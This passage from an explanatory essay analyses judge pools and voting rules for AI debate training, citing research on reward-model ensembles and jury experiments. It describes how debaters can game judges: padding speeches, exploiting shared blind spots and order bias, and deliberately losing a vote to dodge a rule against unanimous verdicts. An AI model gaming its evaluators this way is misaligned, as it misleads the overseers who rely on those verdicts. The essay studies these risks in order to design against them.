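Both rules rely on the members disagreeing about a bad answer. Suppose ten judges score speeches, and a trick adds 0.3 to the score that one of them gives. The average rises by only 0.03, and the lowest score probably doesn't rise at all. If the trick adds 0.3 to every judge's score, the average and the lowest score both rise by 0.3, however many judges there are. The judges disagree no more than before, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't increase.

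*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) divides judges' errors into three kinds. A judge who is equally generous to every answer to a question does no harm, because the ranking of the answers stays the same. Errors specific to one judge tend to average out. Errors that depend on the answer and are shared by all the judges remain exploitable after averaging, and they don't show up as disagreement among the judges.

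The paper cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that ensembles of reward models don't remove the errors their members share. Ensembles work better when their members differ before training on preference data. Two judges that start as the same model and train on slightly different examples may keep most of the same weaknesses. This is a reason to choose judges with different origins for a debate pool instead of adding copies of one.

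How the judges' errors overlap also matters. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* mentions concurrent work by Chen showing that the correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three judges each err half the time, and any two of them err together a quarter of the time, as independent judges would. All three could still err together a quarter of the time, or never. A debater looking for one trick that works on the whole pool needs all the judges to fail together, and comparing them two at a time could miss those failures.

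Using more judges does not always improve accuracy much. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters could judge whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best one, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The study then formed every possible jury of three from the five best judges and took the majority verdict. Voting improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

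If three judges were each right 89% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time (0.89³ + 3 × 0.89² × 0.11). A gain of almost nothing suggests that the judges mostly fail on the same answers. That would be unsurprising, since the five judges with the best individual results in the study come from only two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen3, so any three of them include at least two from the same family.

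Some of this overlap may come from the grading. Laddha and colleagues used an automatic check to decide which answers were correct, and if it parsed an answer incorrectly, every judge that read the answer properly would be marked wrong. The judges also had a reference answer, which debate judges don't. So the 0.06 points can't be used to predict how much bias a debate pool would share, but they do show that the number of judges is a poor estimate of how many independent opinions a pool contains.

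Giving the same model different personas may not help much either. Laddha and colleagues told their best judges to be strict, lenient or especially concerned with logic, among other instructions, and accuracy varied by no more than 0.55%. The judges could still have made different mistakes at a similar rate. But a judge told to value liberty may still share the underlying model's bias toward long answers, and some text wins over many model judges without containing any argument.

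A pool that included both people and models might do better. If a trick works only on models, halving their share of the pool halves the trick's average benefit. People and models do seem to differ in some ways. In the detective debates, human judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, whereas several of the legal AI judges leaned towards the second party. Both people and models may be swayed by length, so mixing them might not reduce that bias.

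### Winning over everyone on a question of values

If every type of judge accepts a speech about how to weigh health against liberty, there is no answer key for checking whether they were right. The philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca offered another standard in *The New Rhetoric*, first published in French in 1958. They distinguished arguments aimed at a particular audience from arguments meant to convince every reasonable person, which they called the universal audience. An appeal to asthma made only because the judge is known to care about health is the first kind, while an argument about fairness that the speaker would be willing to make to anyone is the second.

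A mixed pool might look like a practical version of the universal audience, because it can reward reasons that people with different values accept. This could be worthwhile even when the question has no right answer. A resident who puts liberty first may find the car ban easier to accept if its supporters gave her a reason that she recognises as one.

But no one could recruit the universal audience, which Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca describe as something speakers imagine. They accept that people in different cultures and periods will imagine it differently. Any judge pool, however varied, is a particular audience. If all the judges grew up with the same assumption, a debater can build on it without any of them objecting.

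The main objection to treating wide acceptance as correctness is that whole societies have agreed on things that were wrong. In many places, a speech claiming that women were unfit to vote would once have won over judges who were rich or poor, religious or secular, urban or rural. A debater trained against a pool drawn from all those groups would have learned to use the claim because it worked on so many types of judge. The people best placed to object might not have been in the pool.

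A defender of the universal audience can reply that it contains only reasonable people, and that those judges were not being reasonable. The organisers would then have to decide who counts as reasonable before choosing the judges. If they exclude anyone who rejects an argument they consider good, they learn nothing new from agreement among the remaining judges, and if they exclude nobody, they are again only counting how many judges an argument persuades.

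An argument that every judge accepts can also mislead by leaving something out. The general argument in the car-ban example was that a similar city had tried a ban and that most of its residents and shopkeepers wanted to keep it. Both types of judge can accept this because it doesn't depend on whether cleaner air is worth a loss of freedom. The evidence may be accurate, and a judge may be right to give it some weight. But the residents who wanted the ban lifted might have lost something important, and a debater rewarded for winning over every type of judge has little reason to mention them.

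## What happens when both debaters adapt to the same judges?

So far, the opponent in the car-ban debate has mostly given the same speech every time. In self-play the opponent learns too, so within a few thousand verdicts it may learn to answer a speech that often wins now.

Each debater in this contest chooses a mix of arguments, meaning how often to use each one. If one debater uses argument a and the other uses b, the first debater's expected win rate is

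W(a, b) = Σ qₜ · Pₜ(a, b)

where Pₜ(a, b) is the chance that a judge of type t sides with the first debater. The second debater wins the rest. Because one side's gain is always the other's loss, game theorists call this a zero-sum game, which is how Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set up the original proposal.

The debaters are in equilibrium when neither could win more often by changing its mix while the other's stays the same. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium mix also guarantees a debater a minimum win rate whatever the opponent does. The definition does not require the arguments to be honest.

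### A learning opponent favours the majority appeal

Suppose both sides of the car-ban debate can give a health appeal, a liberty appeal or a general argument. The pool is again 60% health-first and 40% liberty-first, and every judge starts undecided. Each speech moves a judge's score as much as in the earlier logistic model, but the opponent's speech now counts against the debater's. The table shows the debater's win rate.

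| Debater's speech | Against a health appeal | Against a liberty appeal | Against a general argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health appeal | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Liberty appeal | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| General argument | 45% | 60% | 50% |

The health appeal beats both alternatives, so both debaters end up using it. Against the fixed opponent, the general argument did slightly better, winning 62% of debates to the health appeal's 60%. But when the opponent also gives a general argument, that 62% falls to 50% with every judge. The health appeal drops only five points with each group, winning 85% of health-first judges instead of 90%, and 10% of liberty-first judges instead of 15%.

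The majority needed to make the health appeal the best choice therefore falls from about 63% to 54%. These figures depend on assumed win rates and on the assumption that the two speeches offset each other, but they show that the best speech against a fixed opponent can stop being the best once the opponent learns.

### Judges on a line

Suppose the judges differ only in how they balance liberty against health, on a scale from 0 (only liberty matters) to 10 (only health matters). The pool has five equally common types of judge, at 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9, and each judge sides with the debater whose speech is closer to her position. A debater at 7 can't lose more than half its debates. An opponent at 6 wins over only the judges at 2 and 4, and an opponent at 8 wins over only those at 8 and 9. Both debaters therefore move to 7, the position of the median judge.

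This is the median voter theorem. In Black's 1948 version, which Vlek describes in *Duncan Black*, a committee adopts the median motion if all its members have single-peaked preferences. A member's preferences are single-peaked when they have a favourite point on the line and like other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. In 1957, Anthony Downs applied the same reasoning to competition between two parties.

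Only the order of the judges matters, so if the type at 9 came to care even more about health and moved to 10, the debaters would stay at 7. The result also requires that every judge always picks the closer speech and has no prior preference for either side. When political scientists relax such assumptions, the parties usually stop short of meeting. Grofman (2004) concludes in *Downs and Two Party Convergence* that two-party competition pushes parties together but that we should generally expect them to remain apart.

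Real judges are less predictable. Suppose a judge at x prefers a speech at a to a speech at b with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−kD)), where D = (b − x)² − (a − x)² measures how much closer a is. A small k means that her choice is noisy. When both debaters stand at the same point, neither gains from a small step away if

Σ qₜ · pₜ(1 − pₜ) · (xₜ − a) = 0

This makes *a* the average of the judges' positions, weighted by the number of judges of each type and how persuadable they are. If all five types are undecided, the average is 6. If the type at 2 sides with the same debater 95% of the time, its weight falls to about a fifth of what it was, and the average rises to 6.8.

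The average is an equilibrium only if larger moves don't raise a debater's win rate either. That holds if the win rate is a suitably concave function of the debater's position, which requires enough noise in the verdicts. With k = 0.1, a speech at 7 wins 48% of debates against one at the average of 6, so staying at 6 is better. With k = 1, it wins 54%, so the average is no longer an equilibrium.

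Judges may also disagree about several things at once, such as health, liberty and the cost of the ban. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's result fails once candidates differ in more than one dimension. They give conditions under which no rival can beat the mean voter's favourite position if winning takes a 64% majority. If a judge pool met those conditions and its judges chose without noise, a debater at the mean could lose most debates against a well-prepared opponent, but it would win at least about 36% of them.

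### Appeals that beat each other in a circle

Suppose the car-ban debate has a third appeal, about what the ban would cost or save, and the pool contains three equally common types of judge.

| Judge type | Prefers most | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-first | Health | Liberty | Cost |
| Liberty-first | Liberty | Cost | Health |
| Cost-first | Cost | Health | Liberty |

Each judge sides with the debater whose appeal she ranks higher. Health beats liberty two to one because health-first and cost-first judges both prefer it. Liberty beats cost by the same margin, and cost beats health. Each judge's ranking is consistent, but the pool's majority preferences form a cycle. The three appeals can't be ordered along a line that fits these rankings, because the middle option on such a line would be no judge's last choice, and here each appeal is some judge's last choice.

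A debater who always appeals to health loses two debates in three to an opponent who has learned to talk about cost. Even a small imbalance helps the opponent. If the debater uses health 40% of the time and each of the other two appeals 30% of the time, an opponent who always talks about cost wins 51.7% of debates. The only safe strategy is to use each appeal a third of the time, which wins half the debates against any opponent.

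*Black's Single-Peakedness Condition* recounts that Black was looking for a way to rule out such cycles when he thought of single-peaked preferences. In AI training, these cycles are a problem for reward models, which would have to score health above liberty, liberty above cost, and cost above health. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences only if they contain no such cycle.

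A maximal lottery is a rule from social choice theory that can handle cycles. One option's margin over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A maximal lottery chooses among the options at random, with probabilities set so that no other random choice has a positive average margin over it. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it. In the three-way cycle, it gives each appeal a probability of one third. Finding a maximal lottery is the same calculation as finding the equilibrium of a two-player game. A debater that has reached equilibrium in front of unknown judges is therefore playing a maximal lottery over its arguments, at least when both sides have the same appeals available and the judges have no prior leaning.

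*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) brought this kind of equilibrium into language-model training. Its preference model takes two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. Training then looks for an equilibrium policy of the resulting game. The method can handle cyclic preferences because the preference model doesn't have to rank all the answers.

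The equilibrium mix also changes smoothly with the pool of judges. If health-first judges made up 40% of the pool and the other types 30% each, the equilibrium would be 40% health, 40% cost and 20% liberty. Liberty falls because it loses to health, while cost, which beats health, becomes more useful. A model trained to maximise a single score would instead pick one appeal and could switch abruptly to another after a tiny change in the pool, as Munos and colleagues show with a similar three-way example.

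*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning leads to a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. The paper also compares Nash learning with standard RLHF by training copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, to name a favourite colour. The feedback came from simulated people whose preferences the researchers had chosen. When those preferences formed a cycle, Nash learning through self-play produced red, green and blue about a third of the time each. Standard RLHF settled on green every time, though the preferences did not favour it.

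Another of their experiments helps explain why the health appeal overtook the general argument. Two in five people ranked red first, green second and blue last, and the rest ranked blue first, red second and green last. Against an opponent that picks a color at random, red does best, because everyone prefers it to green. But 60% of the people prefer blue to red. RLHF chose red. Self-play chose blue, because an opponent that learns soon stops choosing green, and red then loses its advantage.

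The models in these experiments only had to produce one word, with no argument and no reply from an opponent, so the experiments test the mathematics more than they test debate.

### Appeals that come and go

Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not settle there. Once a model has learned to appeal to health, its copies can win more often against it by talking about cost. When appeals to cost become common, appeals to liberty win more often, and when those become common, appeals to health do. Researchers who saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every few thousand debates might find one that talked almost entirely about asthma, then one about budgets, then one about freedom.

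Each checkpoint could beat the previous one two times in three and still be no better than the model from three checkpoints earlier. A rising win rate against recent copies would look like progress even if the model was cycling through the same strategies.

Munos and colleagues point out that, with the usual learning methods, the average of all past policies approaches equilibrium while the latest policy may not. The debater might use each appeal a third of the time over the whole training run, yet the version its developers release might use only one. Their method, Nash-MD, trains the model against a blend of its current and original versions, and they prove that the latest policy converges in a simplified setting. They also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty gives the game exactly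 one equilibrium. That equilibrium is a compromise between winning and staying close to the original model, so a debater that talked mostly about health before training would probably still use health more than a third of the time.

Irving and colleagues worried about a related instability. Agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty because they no longer encounter it, and then lose to a copy that happens to lie. Similarly, a debater that hasn't faced a liberty appeal in a long time could forget how to answer one.

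This is so far only a prediction from the model, but cycles can arise even with a single judge. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that, in recent studies, even GPT-4 often preferred answer A to B, B to C, and C to A when comparing two at a time, and that rewording its instructions in six ways brought only limited improvement. Letting the judge reason first may not help, since *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning made judge models more accurate at choosing between pairs of answers but less consistent across pairs. These findings concern the general quality of answers, so they don't show that appeals to health, liberty and cost would form a cycle.

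### Where debates differ from elections

Candidates in the median voter theorem can adopt each other's policies, but in the car-ban debate, one debater has to defend the ban and the other has to attack it. The debaters can converge only in how they argue. For example, both might talk about health, or both might sound like moderates who take health and liberty seriously.

This restriction comes from assigning the sides. In the original proposal, each agent chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a formal model of that version. Both debaters give an answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the ban would reduce asthma, and then argue. Each debater's reward depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is.

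The model has a single judge. If a pool of judges heard the same arguments and still ended up with different beliefs, the median of those beliefs would be the answer closest to them on average. Both debaters would then do best to give the median judge's answer, as Downs's parties do, even if it was wrong.

Judges' prior leanings matter more in a debate with assigned sides. If most of the pool already favours the ban, the debater defending it can win most debates at equilibrium without arguing any better than its opponent. Self-play partly hides this, because a model that argues each side half the time wins half its debates overall, but the leanings still affect which judges it tries to persuade.

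Speaking order can also undo the protection that mixing provides. In the three-way cycle, using each appeal a third of the time is safe only if the opponent has to choose without hearing the debater's speech. A second speaker who hears a health appeal can reply with cost, and it can also find a winning reply to either of the other two appeals, so it wins two debates in three. The same model would learn to commit to an appeal when it speaks first and to counter its opponent's appeal when it speaks second. Its choice would therefore depend on speaking order as well as on the judges.

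Kovařík and Carey prove that in their model the second speaker is never at a disadvantage. They suggest reversing the speaking order to see how much the rewards change. If the change is large, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. Randomising the order makes the contest fair to the debaters, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate.

### What a judge learns when both sides make the same appeal

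In Kovařík and Carey's model, the world is a long list of facts, and each debater can reveal N of them before the judge runs out of patience. The debaters never lie because, by assumption, the opponent would expose a lie and the judge would check and punish it. The judge begins with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is and updates them correctly.

If each debater can reveal N facts and the answer depends on no more than N, the best strategy leads to the truth, because either debater could reveal all the relevant facts alone. This can fail if the answer depends on even one more fact. Suppose each debater can reveal ten facts, and the ban will work only if eleven conditions hold. Even if all eleven hold, the defender can't prove the case alone, and the opponent can talk about something else. A debate can also go wrong when each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, or when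 one debater keeps raising minor problems that take several turns to explain away.

Kovařík and Carey get better results when each fact is an independent piece of evidence. The judge's final belief, in log-odds, is then

prior + evidence for − evidence against

where log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose a judge starts out 60% confident in the ban, and borrow this formula for her overall opinion. If both debaters make health appeals of equal strength, the appeals cancel out and she ends up where she started, at 60%. Her verdict then reflects her prior leaning, even if both speeches were excellent.

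If judges share a bias toward longer speeches, debaters can exploit it by padding. When both pad equally, neither gains an advantage, but a debater who stopped while the other continued would lose votes. Both therefore keep padding, and each judge has less evidence to read.

Debaters who use the same appeal can still help the judge. When both talk about health, they may have to argue about the same facts, such as how far pollution would fall, and the side with better evidence can gain an advantage. If that side's evidence moves the judge's log-odds by 1.5 in its favor and the opponent's moves them back by 0.7, her confidence in that side rises from 60% to 77%. A health-first judge might learn more from this debate than from one in which the defender talks only about asthma and the opponent talks only about freedom.

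When both debaters adapt to the same judges, the harm comes from evidence that neither mentions. In the independent-evidence model, the judge's error in log-odds is the difference between the unmentioned evidence on the two sides. If both debaters leave out arguments about liberty, the omission does no harm when those arguments are evenly balanced, but when they strongly favour one side, the judge never finds out. That side's debater has no reason to bring them up if most of the pool would rather hear about health.

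*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that, for questions with provable answers, the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected reward wherever a debate protocol of the kind it describes exists. That is some reason to trust self-play on those questions. The guarantee doesn't cover the choice between health and liberty. If both debaters talk about asthma, a judge who puts liberty first gets little help with the question she cares about most, and she will probably vote the way she was already leaning.

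## How do the mix of judges and the voting rule change the winning strategy?

Whoever organises a debate decides who is in the judge pool and how the judges' votes become a reward. Either decision can change which speech wins, even if every judge reacts to every speech as before. The car-ban calculations have mostly used a 60/40 mix of two judge types and one judge per debate. To see what happens when this setup changes, suppose again that the opponent always gives the same speech.

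### Changing who is in the pool

When there is one unknown judge, the health appeal beats the general argument once about 63% of the judges in the pool put health first. The distance between the two types of judge also has an effect, which reverses as the distance grows.

Suppose a judge's score for a speech is 2.20 − 3.93d², where d is the distance between what the speech stresses and what the judge cares about. If the two types of judge are one unit apart, a speech aimed exactly at one type wins 90% of that type and 15% of the other, which matches the usual figures. A compromise speech, halfway between the types, does equally well with both. That makes it a general argument, though a different one from the evidence about a similar city.

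| Distance between the types | Health appeal, 60/40 pool | Compromise speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 88% |
| 1 | 60% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 50% |
| 2 | 54% | 15% |

When the types of judge are close together, the choice of strategy hardly matters. At a distance of 1, the compromise is much better. Beyond about 1.4, the compromise pleases none of the judges, and the debater does better by not trying to win over the liberty-first judges. Making a pool more polarised can therefore lead debaters to abandon compromise.

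Adding types of judge to the pool makes a speech aimed at one type less likely to win. If the pool contains n equally common types, such a speech wins 0.15 + 0.75/n of its debates, which is 53% with two types, 40% with three and 30% with five. A general argument that still works on every type continues to win 62%. But each new type may reject some of the arguments that suited the others. If each type accepts four arguments in five, independently of the other types, 64% of arguments suit both types in a pool of two, 33% suit all five in a pool of five and 11% suit all ten in a pool of ten. Adding types therefore increases the advantage of general arguments but makes them harder to find. Arguments that exploit a bias shared by every type still work however many types the organisers add.

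The winning strategy depends more on which weaknesses the judges share than on their demographics. Suppose exploiting a weakness adds 1.6 points to the score given by each judge who has it, while the same effort spent on evidence adds 1 point with every judge. If long answers sway all the judges, padding raises the average score more than evidence does, whatever the judges' ages or religious beliefs. If long answers sway only half of them and a confident tone sways only the other half, each trick adds only 0.8 points on average, so evidence is the better strategy. Recruiting judges from more backgrounds helps only if their weaknesses differ.

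Judges built on models from different companies can still share a bias. Carro and colleagues tested small open models from three developers, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and all three favoured whichever argument came first. When instructed to hold the correct general belief about a topic, Qwen chose the right answer 86% of the time if the argument for it came first and 58% if it came second. The figures were 87% and 53% for Llama, and 72% and 20% for Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such bias. Organisers need to know about an order bias before they can correct for it.

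Judges also differ in ability. When Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with a weakened judge, the critic swayed it easily and its verdicts were much less accurate. When the solver could reply to the critic, the share of correct solutions rose almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply. A pool that includes weak judges may therefore need longer debates. Even with the reply, though, the weakened judge's verdicts got worse at about the same rate as the standard judge's had, from a lower starting point.

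### From one judge to a panel

The table below keeps the 60/40 mix but changes the voting rule. It compares the health appeal and the general argument with the side-by-side speech that wins 72% of health-first judges and 58% of liberty-first ones. We assume that votes are independent given the transcript and each judge's type, so knowing how the other judges voted doesn't help predict any one judge's vote.

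| Rule | Health appeal | General argument | Side-by-side speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge drawn from the pool | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Majority of five judges drawn independently | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Majority of a fixed panel, three health-first and two liberty-first | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Four votes out of five on the fixed panel | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Unanimity on the fixed panel | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
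| Win rate with the worst type | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

When the organisers draw five judges independently, each has a 0.60 chance of voting for the health appeal. The chance that at least three do so is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

Replacing 0.60 with 0.62 (and 0.40 with 0.38) gives a 0.72 chance of winning a majority. This chance rises whenever the average vote rises, so a majority of independently drawn judges ranks speeches in the same order as a single unknown judge does.

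On the fixed panel, the health appeal wins all three health-first judges with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and then it needs nobody else. It wins exactly two of them with probability 0.243 and then needs at least one liberty-first judge, which has a probability of 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775. It wins exactly one with probability 0.027 and then needs both liberty-first judges, which has a probability of 0.15² = 0.0225. The total is

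0.729 + 0.243 × 0.2775 + 0.027 × 0.0225 = 0.80

The general argument has a 62% chance of persuading each judge, so it still wins 72% of its debates. It would need a 67% chance with each judge to win as often as the health appeal.

The ranking flips because health-first judges always hold a majority of the fixed panel, while about 32% of independently drawn panels have a liberty-first majority. A debater before the fixed panel can ignore the two liberty-first judges with almost no effect on its chance of winning.

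Requiring four votes instead of three puts the general argument ahead again. It gets four votes 37% of the time, while the health appeal does so only 21% of the time because it needs at least one liberty-first judge. If the vote must be unanimous, the general argument wins with probability 0.62⁵ = 0.09 and the health appeal with probability 0.9³ × 0.15² = 0.02. The side-by-side speech is the best of the three under four of the six rules. It loses to the health appeal by less than a percentage point on the fixed panel, and to the general argument only when the worst judge type determines the reward.

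Independent voting is a strong assumption, especially if judges of the same type are copies of one model. At the other extreme, all the judges of a type vote the same way, so the type with more seats decides the debate. The health appeal then wins 90% of debates on the fixed panel, against 62% for the general argument. It also wins more often on independently drawn panels, at 0.68 × 0.90 + 0.32 × 0.15, or about 66%. So drawing judges at random doesn't preserve the single-judge ranking if judges of the same type vote the same way.

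Organisers can avoid the flip by rewarding a debater for its share of the votes instead of the verdict, as Kenton and colleagues did with their eight samples. On the fixed panel, the health appeal then earns an average of (3 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.15)/5 = 0.60 and the general argument earns 0.62. Both averages are the same as with a single unknown judge, whether or not the panel's judges vote as a block.

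Rewarding vote share also helps with large panels. Under majority rule, a debater that already expects more than half the votes gains almost nothing by improving its speech. With 101 independently drawn judges, for example, the health appeal wins about 98% of debates and the general argument about 99%.

A unanimity rule also has to specify who wins when the judges disagree. If the ban fails unless all five accept it, its defender needs five votes and its opponent needs one. The defender will look for an argument that no judge rejects, while the opponent can target only the judge who is easiest to persuade. Since self-play trains one model on both sides, the model would learn both strategies and choose between them based on how many votes it needs.

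### Would a jury be harder to fool?

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors. In a paper on the problem, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk, according to Carro and colleagues. A debater who uses a false claim to exploit one judge's error still has to convince the other judges.

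Suppose a debater can choose among 1,000 false claims, and each of five judges would wrongly accept 100 of them. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority would accept only about nine. A claim picked at random would then fool the majority less than 1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single judge. But a debater trained on verdicts doesn't pick at random, and it needs to find only one of the nine.

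That is the difference between average-case and worst-case robustness, and Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial. They also warn about shared biases. If all the judges in the example share a blind spot covering 50 of the claims, a majority will accept at least those 50, no matter how many similar judges are added.

When judges share a blind spot, a unanimous verdict can also be less trustworthy than a divided one. Suppose that in 90% of debates, each of five judges independently sides with the truthful debater 70% of the time, and in the other 10%, the dishonest debater uses a trick that fools all five. The judges then vote unanimously for the truth in 0.9 × 0.7⁵, or 15.1%, of debates, and unanimously for the lie in 0.9 × 0.3⁵ + 0.1, or 10.2%. A unanimous verdict is therefore right only 60% of the time, while a four-to-one verdict is right 93% of the time.

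In Jewish law, the Talmud requires a court to acquit a defendant in a capital case if every judge votes to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* compares this rule with the one Condorcet derived in 1785, which is to convict once enough judges vote to convict. Condorcet's rule suits judges whose errors are independent, because each additional vote to convict is then more evidence of guilt. The Mishnah, the law code at the core of the Talmud, also required a majority of two to convict but only a bare majority to acquit.

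The Talmudic rule would be hard to copy in AI debates. If organisers threw out unanimous verdicts, a debater would learn to lose one vote on purpose, perhaps by insulting the least common type of judge. Organisers could instead keep the reward as it is and have a held-out judge check unanimous debates.

### What happened when panels judged debates

The jury experiments by Carro and colleagues, in a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026, come closest to testing these ideas. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 factual claims about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. Each copy argued an assigned side for three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people judged debates or consultancy sessions. The team grouped these judges by whether their initial general belief about the topic was correct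 or mistaken.

Because the debaters were untrained and didn't know what the judges believed, the results show how different panels respond to the same kind of arguments, not which arguments a debater would learn to use.

#### People

Voting produced the largest gains among the multi-judge methods. The share of correct group decisions rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when the team weighted votes by confidence. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028). However, the groups never actually voted. The team assembled 72 groups of three afterward from people who had read the same debate, and calculated each group's majority. After the debate, weighting by confidence produced only two more correct decisions out of 72 than unweighted voting.

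Most of the gain seems to come from the debate itself. About 59% of the people in the three experiments that supplied these judges were right after the debate. If three such people err independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the figure for the groups. Voting therefore probably added about four percentage points to a single judge's accuracy. The groups also began at 43%, below the average for individuals in those experiments, so they had more room to improve.

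Discussing the debate made people more confident but not more accurate. In one experiment, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. When each person talked with two AI judges instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

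#### Models told what to believe

For the AI panels, the team gave each judge a correct or mistaken general belief in its instructions. The panels had three or seven judges, and one side always had a majority of one. For each debate, the team compared a mostly correct panel with a mostly mistaken one, changing only one judge's belief.

| Panel of Claude Sonnet 4 judges, after the debate | Majority began with the correct belief | Majority began with the mistaken belief |
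|---|---|---|
| Three judges, majority vote | 95% right | 12% right |
| Seven judges, majority vote | 92% right | 21% right |
| Seven judges, weighted by confidence | 81% right | 43% right |

With three judges, changing one member's instructions made a difference of 83 percentage points. Averaged over both kinds of panel, the majority vote was right 54% of the time with three judges and 56% with seven. Neither was significantly more accurate than before the debate, and the larger panels weren't significantly more accurate than the smaller ones.

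This is an extreme form of the fixed panel from the car-ban example. A debater that needs two of three votes and already has two judges instructed to agree with it hardly needs to argue. If it has only one such judge, it must persuade a judge who almost never changes their mind. In the logistic model, the debater gains little with either kind of judge by improving its speech.

Claude judges tended to hold the belief in their instructions more strongly after reading a debate. In three-judge panels that later discussed the case, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges given the correct belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those given the mistaken one.

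People held to their initial beliefs much less than the AI judges did. In rooms with one person and two AI judges, people who started with correct beliefs were 27 to 32 percentage points more accurate than people who started with mistaken ones. For the AI judges, the difference was 62 to 66 points. Persona judges may therefore exaggerate how much real groups differ, and a debater trained on them could learn not to try to persuade people who might have changed their minds.

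The instructions may partly explain this. Judges were told to answer authentically from an assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that ignored good arguments may just have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned perspective.

#### Discussion and diversity

Discussion among copies of Claude mostly made judges conform. In three-judge panels, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

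Requiring consensus also lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022), but much of the drop may come from the scoring, because the team counted panels that never agreed as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels never reached agreement, and the net loss was 19 correct decisions.

Panels of different models did better. The team drew their members from five models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and gave each member a random set of demographic traits, such as a religion and a political party. During discussion, the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), while that of panels of seven Claude copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. With three judges, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't significant.

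How often outnumbered judges changed their answers may explain this. In the seven-judge Claude panels, outnumbered judges switched 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% when they were wrong. In the diverse panels, they switched 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% when they were wrong, so discussion in those panels spread correct answers more than mistaken ones.

The diverse panels varied both the models and the demographic traits, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The judges on these panels were also more accurate from the start, partly because the mistaken beliefs took hold less well in them. Most importantly for judge pools, the team never tested diverse panels that voted without discussion, where different weaknesses should help most directly.

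#### Weighting votes by confidence

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, asks whether pooling several people's ratings, weighting them by confidence, or letting people talk before rating would improve training. Results from Carro and colleagues suggest that weighting by confidence could help when the judges are people. In their experiments with human judges, 61% of those who read a debate chose the right answer, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. But model judges with a mistaken belief in their instructions were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

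Weighting votes by confidence also changes the winning strategy. If three health-first judges support the ban with a confidence of 55 each and two liberty-first judges oppose it with a confidence of 90 each, the ban loses 180 to 165. The debater would then have a reason to avoid antagonizing the minority, which an ordinary majority vote doesn't give it. But it would also gain by making its supporters more confident than the evidence warrants. The consultancy sessions show that this is possible, since they raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell from 51% to 49%.

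### Rewarding agreement across groups

Some systems reward agreement between groups directly, so a large group can't decide the result alone. The simplest rule rewards a debater according to its win rate with the type of judge it persuades least often. In the car-ban example, the general argument scores highest under this rule (0.62), followed by the side-by-side speech (0.58) and the health appeal (0.15), whatever the share of each type in the pool.

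*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule of this kind for training language models. It sorts people into groups by the preferences they express, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards. The paper reports that the minority group's win rate rose by more than 33% without loss to the majority. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) gives more weight during training to the groups the model currently serves worst, without using separate reward models.

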